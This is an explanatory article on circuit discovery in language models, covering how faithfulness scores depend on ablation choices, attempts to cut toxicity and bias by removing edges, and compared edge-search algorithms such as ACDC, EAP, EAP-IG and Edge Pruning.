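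Both tests show whether the 26 heads are enough, but the node test keeps all the connections between them, while the edge test keeps only the listed ones. Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on what information each head passes to which other heads, so the edge test at specific positions matches their hypothesis most closely.

### Why a score above 100 percent is a warning

A score above 100 percent means that the circuit's logit difference between the two names is larger than the model's. At 150 percent, a logit difference of 3.56 would become 5.34, and the odds in favor of the right name would rise from about 35 to 1 to about 210 to 1. Such a circuit would do the task better than the model because it would leave out the parts that reduce the model's logit difference, but it would be as inaccurate a description of the model as a circuit that scored 50 percent.

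A score near 100 percent doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete either. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. Its average logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's, while the circuit they published missed by 0.46. They preferred the larger circuit because of a test they call completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still have similar scores after researchers remove the same heads from both. The larger circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads, and the smaller one did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, the larger circuit's score differed from the model's by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

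### Other choices that change the score

Miller and colleagues also found that values resampled from prompts with three names gave systematically lower scores than means over 100 such prompts. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes but not when they cut edges.

Token positions mattered in both cases. The 26 heads are 18 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small, but each acts at only a few positions, so the circuit contains 1.1 percent of all head-position combinations. Scores were consistently lower when Miller and colleagues kept or ablated each component at every position. Keeping more of the model lowered the score, as it did with the surplus connections.

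Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John…", than when it came second. They rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged into each mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. A mean over so few prompts still contains traces of the specific names in them, which may push the model toward wrong answers.

Even the order of the arithmetic makes a difference. Consider two made-up prompts:

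| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Dividing one average by the other gives 100 percent, while averaging the two scores gives 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the scores instead gave substantially higher results for the IOI circuit. Both methods are still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of a fully ablated model from each average, then divides. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, averages the fractions for individual prompts.

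A single prompt's score can be extreme because it is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. If the model barely prefers the right name, with a difference of 0.01, and the circuit's difference is 2, the score is 20,000 percent. If the model prefers the wrong name, a circuit that answers correctly gets a negative score. Miller and colleagues found several prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore resembles the model on average but not on many single prompts. Miller and colleagues urge researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

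### The Docstring circuit

In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a four-layer model without MLP blocks predicts the next argument name in Python documentation. They kept eight heads and gave all the others values from corrupted prompts. The circuit then chose the right argument 42 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the full model and 17 percent for chance. Adding three more heads raised the circuit's accuracy to 58 percent. However, removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72 percent. Some parts of the full model lower its accuracy on this task, so a circuit can match the model's accuracy while computing the answer differently.

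Heimersheim and Janiak also worked out how the heads feed one another, but left testing those connections for future work. Such a test needs to distinguish between token positions because one head, 1.4, does two jobs. Inside the function's definition, it copies information about an argument to the comma that follows. At the end of the prompt, it finds the argument that the documentation named last. A test that ignores positions leaves the connections for both jobs intact at every position.

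Miller and colleagues tested Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit by cutting edges. The circuit scored significantly higher when they replaced the values on those edges with means than with resampled values. They concluded that if Heimersheim and Janiak had cut edges, they might have trusted their circuit much less using resampled values and more using means. Distinguishing between token positions sharply lowered the scores for both node and edge ablation, whereas it raised them for the IOI circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit apparently relies on computation at positions that its description leaves out.

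Mean ablation does not always give a circuit a higher score. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes edge circuits for the same task in larger models, all tested with values from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both had an accuracy of 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. This is probably because a sparse circuit leaves thousands of edges to replace, so its score depends heavily on the replacement values.

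A third circuit that Miller and colleagues tested recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy was zero when they ablated with resampled values. This is worse than guessing, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which pushed the model toward a wrong answer. Accuracy was far higher with mean values. Miller and colleagues did not criticize the circuit's discoverers for this result, since they had only wanted to find where in the model the recall happens.

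### Matching the test to the claim

Miller and colleagues recommend cutting edges to test a circuit that is specified as a set of edges, and testing at specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. The recommendation rests more on logic than on the measurements, because a node test cannot detect a wrong connection between two heads that are both in the circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* already follows the second part by restoring signals only at the positions that each edge specifies.

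The rule leaves open the replacement value, the measure and the averaging. Miller and colleagues think that these often have no single right setting, because they help define the task. If the replacement values are zeros, for example, the IOI task includes deciding to output a name at all. The rule's recommended test for IOI gave a median well over 100 percent, but the rule doesn't define how large a departure from 100 percent should count as failure. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared used the same procedure, so their scores are not comparable.

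### Cutting a behavior out

To remove a behavior, a researcher has to cut the circuit instead of everything around it, and a circuit that passes the tests above may not be the right thing to cut. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two separate circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Each would look faithful, but cutting only one would change nothing. If a behavior instead depends on a single chain of connections, cutting one link, which is not a circuit by itself, is enough to remove the behavior.

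Li and colleagues searched for such cuts directly, with the aim of making GPT-2 small write less toxic text. They gave each edge $e$ from a sender $A$ a weight $w_e$ between 0 and 1, so that the receiver gets

$$w_e\,v_A + (1-w_e)\,\mu_A$$

where $v_A$ is the sender's actual output and $\mu_A$ is the replacement, either zero or the mean. They then adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize

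$$\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda R$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the prediction loss on 10,000 samples of web text, and $\mathcal L_{\text{toxic}}$ is the loss on highly toxic comments from the message board 4chan. The constant $\alpha$ was 0.2 for zero ablation and 0.15 for mean ablation. $R$ penalizes cuts, and its coefficient $\lambda$ grows during training, so the search first finds a set of cuts that works and then shrinks it. (They print $R$ for this experiment as the sum of the $w_e$, which would reward cuts; the sum of $1-w_e$ fits their description.) Finally, they rounded every $w_e$ to 0 or 1.

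The search cut 12 of the model's 11,611 edges with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation. The table compares both edits with methods that change the model's weights. A classifier rated the toxicity, from 0 to 1, of the model's continuations of toxic prompts. The second column covers only prompts on which the original model scored above 0.9.

| Model | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Same, after toxic text |
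|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut (zero) | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut (mean) | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Task arithmetic trains the model toward toxic text and then subtracts the resulting change in its weights. Joint fine-tuning trains the weights themselves on the two loss terms above, and gradient ascent uses only the loss term for toxic text.

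Cutting 12 edges lowered average toxicity by 28 percent and barely affected performance on ordinary text, where perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from about 71 to 72. The larger drop on the worst prompts is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues chose those prompts because the original model had done badly on them, so almost any change would probably have lowered the toxicity score somewhat.

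Joint fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity and harmed only the model's handling of ordinary text that follows toxic text. Edge ablation was less effective here but did less harm. Task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text to 5.357, while cutting 12 edges raised it only from 4.954 to 5.027, which contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that the 12-edge edit beat task arithmetic on every measure. Cutting 84 edges lowered the loss to 4.895. The edited models write less toxic text but can predict it about as well as before.

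### Edges linked to social bias

Later studies instead chose edges by ranking them with edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient-based estimate of each edge's effect. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) measured how favorably models complete phrases such as "Afghan people are so", and which gender they associate with various professions. It then replaced the signals on the top-ranked edges (400 in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2) with values from a corrupted prompt.

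Bias fell in 11 of 12 tests, by 1 to 71 percent. In GPT-2 Large, the edit raised bias by 9 percent on "Afghan people are so" but lowered it by 71 percent when the phrase began with "As expected". The side effects also varied. In GPT-2 small, bias fell by 36 percent, but performance fell by 23 percent on a grammar test and 20 percent on recognizing names. In Llama-2, bias fell by 35 percent with almost no loss in performance.

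Chandna and colleagues did not cut random edges for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from choosing the right ones. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) included that control in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*. They studied how models tend to continue "We are so" more positively than "They are so", and compared cutting the top 1 percent of edges with cutting the same number of randomly chosen, highly active edges.

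| Model | Fall in bias: top edges | Random edges | Fall on HellaSwag: top edges | Random edges | Rise in perplexity: top edges | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 440 | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% | 2,020 | 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 64.2% | 65.6% | 6,256 | 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 54.0% | 50.4% | 101,349 | 303,301 |

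HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage. Cutting the top edges reduced bias two to four times as much as cutting random edges, so the ranking does identify edges that affect bias. But a model whose perplexity rises by hundreds or more can barely predict text, and it may show less bias simply because its predictions no longer show clear preferences.

Prama and colleagues conclude that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language ability, but their control only weakly supports this. They had proposed that entanglement would make cutting the selected edges more damaging than cutting random ones, but perplexity rose less with the selected edges in all twelve comparisons. The damage may come mostly from replacing hundreds or thousands of signals at once. One percent of the edges is about 325 in GPT-2 small and 5,400 in the Llama models.

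They also report that removing the top 5 percent of edges takes away at least 90 percent of the total attribution score in GPT-2 small and Llama-3. But when they actually patched those edges, measured bias fell by 6 percent in GPT-2 small and 35 percent in Llama-3. A steep decline in attribution scores is therefore poor evidence that cutting a few edges will remove a behavior.

Much of the contrast with the toxicity experiment probably comes from how the edges were chosen. EAP ranked edges only by their effect on bias, so it could select edges that the model needs for everything else. Li and colleagues included the loss on ordinary text in their search and penalized every cut.

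Other comparisons with random edges confirm that small sets can be essential to a behavior. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies sentence completions that depend on whether something is alive. In Qwen 3 4B, cutting the 20 top-ranked edges lowered faithfulness to 0.015, while cutting the most damaging of the other sets of 20 left it at 0.583. *Circuit Condensation* trains models to concentrate a behavior in fewer connections. Cutting the whole IOI circuit in that study lowered median accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. Only 15 percent of the circuit's edges mattered when cut individually, so most of the effect came from cutting them together.

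### Edge edits compared with node edits

None of these experiments shows whether cutting edges removes a behavior more cleanly than removing whole components. Li and colleagues argue that it should, because a head may serve several purposes and cutting edges can spare the connections that serve its other purposes. But they did not test removing whole heads, and neither did Chandna and colleagues or Prama and colleagues.

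Any node edit is also an edge edit, so for a given replacement value, the best set of edges does at least as well as the best set of nodes on the data used to choose them. But it could do worse on new prompts, and a search may not find it. Node ablation mostly can't make an edit as small as the 12-edge one. In the graph that Li and colleagues used, a first-layer head has 145 outgoing edges and a head in the eleventh layer has 15, so 12 cuts can remove an entire component only in the last layer.

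Indirect evidence also suggests that edges are more specific to a task than nodes are. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared a much larger fraction of their nodes than of their edges. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a model has many more edges than nodes and two circuits can connect the same heads in different ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between tasks, and concluded that targeted edits need a finer unit. However, it tested neurons rather than edges, and the neuron circuits varied from one example to the next.

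Ablating edges instead of heads does not help if the score used to rank them measures the wrong thing. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) audited a common node-level method, which ranks attention heads by their link to social bias and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero. Ranking the heads by response length, with no information about fairness, nearly reversed the bias ranking in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (correlation −0.95). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the correlation was −0.77. Within a single prompt the heads did not track length, so length does not fully explain the scores. An edge ranking built from the same comparison of responses could have the same flaw.

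Edge edits are also harder to make permanent. Setting a head's output matrix to zero permanently removes the head. An edge has no weights of its own, because the sender uses one matrix to write to all its readers and the receiver uses another to read all its inputs. The program therefore has to repeat the cut every time the model runs. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses a circuit of top-ranked edges as the unit to edit when trying to change what a model knows, but any change to the weights of a component in that circuit can also affect the component's other connections.

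## Algorithms that search over edges

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but 157 nodes that send a signal, so testing every edge takes about 200 times as many runs as testing every node. Bhaskar and colleagues timed an edge-by-edge search on 200 IOI prompts with one H100 graphics processor. It took 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours, or about 0.57 seconds per edge. At that rate, testing every node would take a minute and a half.

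Testing edges one at a time becomes impractical in larger models. Searching CodeLlama-13B's millions of edges this way would take more than 25 days, even if each test were as fast as on GPT-2 small. Most algorithms for larger models therefore either estimate the effect of every edge from gradients or adjust all the edges together by gradient descent.

### Removing edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, does run the separate tests. It starts with the full graph $G$ as its candidate circuit $H$ and works backward from the output:

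1. It runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every component's output.
2. Starting at the output node, it cuts one incoming edge by replacing that edge's value with the stored one.
3. If the cut raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays cut. Otherwise the program restores it.
4. After testing all the edges into that node, it moves to the node before it and repeats steps 2 and 3, until it reaches the input.

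For an edge from $w$ to $v$, the test in step 3 is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{w\to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G\,\|\,H\big) < \tau$$

where each term is an average over the prompts. The comparison is with $H$ as it stands after all the earlier cuts, so each result depends on which edges have already gone. The threshold also limits only the damage from a single cut. If the program makes $n$ cuts, the final divergence can be anything up to $n\tau$. With $\tau = 0.001$ and 30,000 cuts, that allows a divergence of 30, at which the circuit's predictions would be useless. A researcher therefore has to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately.

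Because the program works backward from the output, it tests all the edges that leave a node before it reaches the node. If it has cut them all, the node can't affect the output, so the program can discard the incoming edges without testing them.

The order in which the program tests a node's incoming edges can change the circuit. In the earlier three-node network, $A$ is 2, $B$ computes $\max(0, A-1) = 1$, and one version of the output is $\max(A/2, B) = 1$. With zero as the replacement value, two orders give these results:

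| Edge into the output tested first | First test | Second test | Test of $A \to B$ | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B \to$ output | Output stays 1, so cut | $A \to$ output: output falls to 0, so keep | Output stays 1, so cut | $A \to$ output |
| $A \to$ output | Output stays 1, so cut | $B \to$ output: output falls to 0, so keep | Output falls to 0, so keep | $A \to B \to$ output |

Both circuits reproduce the output exactly, but they describe different mechanisms, and one has twice as many edges. Conmy and colleagues test senders from later layers first and, within a layer, from the highest-numbered head down. They report one experiment in which the order affected the results.

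On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, about 0.2 percent of the total. Earlier manual analysis had already identified all 68, and they covered all five component types in the manually found circuit. This is good evidence that ACDC kept few irrelevant edges, but it does not show how many relevant ones ACDC missed.

Conmy and colleagues also tested whether search methods would find circuits where none should exist. They reset the weights of a model that had learned to continue repeated sequences, then reran the searches on it. The node-level methods Subnetwork Probing and HISP could still lower the reset network's KL divergence when they replaced activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding spurious circuits.

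### Estimating every edge from one set of gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) predicts the result of each edge test without running it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derived it from a linear approximation. Suppose that node $u$ outputs $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one, and that node $v$ receives the sum $x_v$ of all earlier outputs. Cutting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes that sum by $z'_u - z_u$. If $L$ is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, then for small changes

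$$L(x_v + z'_u - z_u) - L(x_v) \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_v}L$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_v}L$ measures how quickly the loss changes as the receiver's input changes. It is the same for every sender because the receiver adds its inputs, so one calculation per receiver covers all its incoming edges.

Three passes through the model are therefore enough to score every edge. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives $z'_u$ for all 157 senders, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives $z_u$. A backward pass, which computes gradients as in ordinary training, then gives $\nabla_{x_v}L$ at all 445 receiving inputs: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each MLP block and one for the output. To score each of the 32,491 edges, the program multiplies the difference between $z'_u$ and $z_u$ by $\nabla_{x_v}L$, entry by entry, and sums the results. It averages the scores over many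 pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top ones.

ACDC tests each edge only once, so the number of passes it needs grows with the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out. The number of edges is roughly the square of the number of nodes, so Syed and colleagues overstate the growth when they describe it as exponential in the number of nodes. EAP is still much faster, taking 21 seconds on 200 IOI prompts, compared with more than five hours for ACDC.

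The approximation fails when the gradient at the clean value does not reflect how the output changes between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose a receiver outputs $\min(x, 1)$ for input $x$, and a single sender supplies 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Cutting the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is zero and EAP scores the edge zero.

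Gradients can't rank edges when the metric is KL divergence from the original model's prediction. Before any ablation, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and every edge gets the same score. Syed and colleagues therefore used task scores such as the logit difference, even though Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence for ACDC.

EAP's estimates can be poor even when gradients are not zero. On the Docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the measured effects of cutting the same edges. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance and tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. In one extreme case, cutting an edge slightly raised the logit difference, but EAP predicted a much larger rise because it assumed the initial slope would stay constant.

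Despite these errors, EAP's edges matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC's did on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tried. This does not make EAP's circuits faithful, because a set of edges can overlap well with a reference circuit and still omit a connection that the rest depend on. Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits with about 3.4 percent of the model's edges on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. The KL divergence was 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP, while choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69.

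### Gradients between the clean and corrupted prompts

A gradient taken only at the clean prompt cannot register a change that happens further along the way to the corrupted one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the two. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

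$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_v}L\Big(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings and $m$ is the number of points. They found that five points were enough in practice, so the method needs about five times as much computation as EAP.

In the example with a ceiling of 1, suppose the sender's output rises in proportion to the blend. The five points then have inputs of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the two points below the ceiling and 0 at the other three, for an average of 0.4. Multiplying by the change in the sender's output, −2, gives a score of −0.8, close to the true effect of −1. More points would bring the estimate closer. The method also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is generally not zero at a blended prompt.

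In a real network, blending the embeddings changes every earlier component at once, so the average does not converge to the effect of cutting a single edge. A variant blends the outputs of individual components instead. Hanna and colleagues found that this variant performed similarly but was slower, because its running time grows with the number of layers.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact tests of individual edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG was at least as faithful as EAP on all six. EAP failed most on subject–verb agreement, in prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". It scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, although that edge was essential for high faithfulness, and it selected many heads without selecting any edges into them. After these disconnected heads were removed, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 or 200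 edges.

EAP-IG's ranking of roughly the 50 most important edges agreed better with exact tests than EAP's did. A circuit depends far more on these edges than on the order of the thousands that are nearly irrelevant. Across the full list of edges, EAP-IG's ranking was less accurate than EAP's, and its estimates of individual effects were not consistently more accurate.

Exact tests did not always give the best circuit. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, they quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while both gradient methods leveled off near 0.6. But on hypernymy, where the model names the category of a word such as "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges and exact tests did not. Even an exact score only measures the effect of cutting one edge in an otherwise intact model, whereas testing a circuit means cutting thousands of edges together.

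### Learning which edges to keep

A learned mask allows a search to consider many cuts at once. It uses the same blend of original and replacement values as the search for toxic connections in GPT-2 small, with a number $z_{ji}$ for each edge that runs from 0 (cut) to 1 (keep):

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_j$ is the sender's current output, $\tilde y_j$ is its replacement, and $f_i$ is the receiver's computation. Because the model's output varies smoothly with every $z_{ji}$, gradient descent can adjust them all while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective combines KL divergence with a term that favors removing edges.

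A circuit must either include or exclude each edge, so intermediate mask values are a problem. If the program settles on 0.5 for many edges, rounding them at the end may produce a model that behaves quite differently. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) addresses this by drawing each mask value at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the distribution, so the program repeatedly tries nearly discrete circuits during the search.

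Bhaskar and colleagues first used masks only on edges, but had difficulty reaching very sparse circuits. They then added a mask $z_j$ for each sending node and kept an edge only to the extent that both masks allowed it:

$$\tilde z_{ji} = z_{ji}\,z_j$$

Edge Pruning includes a node search to speed up its selection of edges. Setting one node mask to zero removes up to 409 edges in GPT-2 small, which is much faster than removing them separately. The search can still remove single edges from the remaining nodes.

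On IOI with many templates, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. The next table compares the methods at the same circuit size, about 3.4 percent of the edges. ACDC was too slow to run on the larger dataset.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
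| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

EAP is much faster than Edge Pruning on a small dataset. Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so its running time hardly grows with the dataset, and with 100,000 prompts it was the fastest and most faithful method. The extra data did not help EAP, because its errors come from its approximation.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and False", with a prompt that gave either written instructions or three solved examples. The circuit for the instruction prompt had 1,041 edges and the circuit for the example prompt had 1,464, each less than 0.04 percent of the model's edges. The circuit's accuracy was 79.25 percent with instructions and 87.25 percent with examples, compared with 82 and 89.25 percent for the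 full model.

The circuits shared 653 edges, and those edges alone reached 72.5 percent accuracy with instructions and 68.25 percent with examples, well above chance. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, but acknowledged that a circuit with hundreds of edges remains difficult to interpret. The circuits matched the model's individual answers on 90 and 91.25 percent of prompts, less often than the accuracies suggest.

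### Uniform gradient sampling

Uniform gradient sampling, from Li and Janson, uses random mask values in a way that makes the gradient easier to interpret. For each edge $k$, the program stores an estimated probability $\theta_k$ that the edge belongs in the circuit. With $w = \theta_k(1-\theta_k)$, it then draws the edge's mask value $\alpha_k$ as follows:

| Mask value $\alpha_k$ | Probability | If $\theta_k = 0.5$ | If $\theta_k = 0.9$ |
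|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keep the edge) | $\theta_k - w/2$ | 0.375 | 0.855 |
| Any value between 0 and 1, equally likely | $w$ | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0 (cut the edge) | $1 - \theta_k - w/2$ | 0.375 | 0.055 |

The program draws intermediate values most often for edges it is unsure about, and only these draws contribute to an edge's gradient. If every other mask value stays fixed, the average gradient over a uniform draw is

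$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \alpha_k}\,d\alpha_k = \mathcal L(\alpha_k = 1) - \mathcal L(\alpha_k = 0)$$

which is exactly the change in loss from restoring the edge. The sampled gradient is thus a noisy but unbiased estimate of a real edge test. Since the program draws the other mask values at random too, it in effect tests the edge in many partly ablated models rather than only in the intact one. The penalty on circuit size then pushes $\theta_k$ down unless the edge reduces the loss by enough to justify its inclusion.

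Li and Janson found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220 when they used values from corrupted prompts as replacements. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss had about 800 edges, so theirs was 52 percent smaller. Their circuit's loss was also 48 percent lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size. Their method gave the best combination of size and loss on both IOI and Greater-Than under every replacement value they tested. It also outperformed an edge version of the sampling scheme that Edge Pruning uses, though they did not test Edge Pruning itself.

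Mask-based methods require more memory than the others. Mueller and colleagues could run one, uniform gradient sampling, on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, but it needed too much memory for models with 2 billion parameters or more.

### Backup connections

Some edges matter only when others are missing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues analyze this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by treating a receiver and its inputs as a logic gate. An AND gate needs every input, while an OR gate needs only one. In what they call an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

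| Gate | Corrupting one input of a clean run | Restoring one input of a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Removes the signal | Changes nothing |
| OR | Changes nothing | Restores the signal |
| ADDER | Removes part of the signal | Restores part of the signal |

Most searches start from a clean run and look for edges whose corruption damages the output. They can find all the edges of an AND or ADDER gate, but they can miss edges of an OR gate because one edge can compensate for the loss of another. For example, suppose two senders each supply 1 to the receiver that outputs $\min(x, 1)$. Cutting either edge leaves the output at 1, so testing each edge in the intact model would find neither. ACDC keeps one of the two because it tests the second edge after cutting the first, and the order of testing determines which one it keeps. A learned mask also tends to keep only one, since a spare edge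 increases the penalty without reducing the loss.

EAP scores both edges zero because the receiver is on the flat part of its curve. Chen and colleagues conclude that linear estimates miss OR gates entirely, which can make a circuit unfaithful because cutting both edges removes the signal. Integrated gradients should avoid this problem in this example. Blending the prompts lowers both inputs together, so the average gradient over five points is again 0.4 and each edge scores −0.4. An approximation can therefore detect a redundant connection that exact tests of single edges miss.

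A circuit with only one edge from each OR gate can reproduce the model's output, and it is smaller without the backup edges. But the missing edges matter to a researcher who wants to explain the whole mechanism or to remove a behavior, as in Wang and colleagues' example of two separate circuits. Testing every pair of edges would reveal pairs that back each other up, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs, and testing them at 0.57 seconds each would take more than nine years.

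Chen and colleagues propose running the search in both directions, once from a clean run and once from a corrupted run. An edge found only in the clean search belongs to an AND gate, one found only in the corrupted search belongs to an OR gate, and one found in both belongs to an ADDER gate. The two circuits must be similar in size. If the clean search keeps many more edges, weak ADDER edges will appear only there, and the method will mislabel them as AND edges.

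The labels were checked by cutting one or two edges into the same receiver in IOI circuits from GPT-2 small. The second cut added little to the damage from the first in AND gates, but substantially more in ADDER gates. A single cut had little effect on OR gates, but this is weak confirmation because the method gives that label to edges whose corruption had not seemed important.

### Node and edge searches on the same benchmark

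Mueller et al.'s MIB benchmark also compares node and edge searches. The scores below again measure the gap between the circuits' task performance and the model's, averaged over circuits with 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, so zero is best. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges.

| Search method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
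|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Nodes, one gradient | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Edges, one gradient (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Edges, integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

A hypothetical method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2 percent of the edges but matched the model from 5 percent onward would score about 0.035. If its circuits recovered nothing at 20 percent and matched the model from 50 percent onward, it would score 0.35. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge circuits score close to the better value, 0.035, and node circuits score close to 0.35.

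Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor node scores mainly to the number of edges each node adds to a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block has 408 outgoing edges, too many for a circuit limited to 1 percent of the model's edges. The benchmark therefore shows that circuits found by edge search need far fewer connections, but not that they need fewer components, because 5 percent of the edges is over 1,600, enough to involve every node.

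On IOI, exact tests of single edges scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the best result for that model. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B they scored 0.49, while EAP-IG scored 0.02. The exact tests were so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run them on fewer prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Testing each edge independently may explain the rest.

The benchmark also has a score that rewards circuits for doing the task well, even if they do it better than the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports this score for 11 combinations of task and model, and an edge method led in nine. On multiple-choice questions, the node search with integrated gradients scored highest for both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its lead was negligible for Gemma, at 1.71 against 1.70, but large for Llama, at 1.87 against 1.22. The test set had only 50 questions,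 and a score above 1 means the circuits tended to favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. The result supports using a node search to find components that help with a task, but not to find a faithful description of the model.

The shared task invited other researchers to improve on these methods, and all three teams in this part scored edges or whole paths. One team used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning and then averaged the result with three gradient-based rankings. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised the task performance score to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG, but the distance from the model stayed at 0.03. Another team scored complete paths. On IOI, its circuits matched GPT-2 small closely, at a distance of 0.02, but matched Qwen-2.5 0.5B much less well, at a distance of 0.57.

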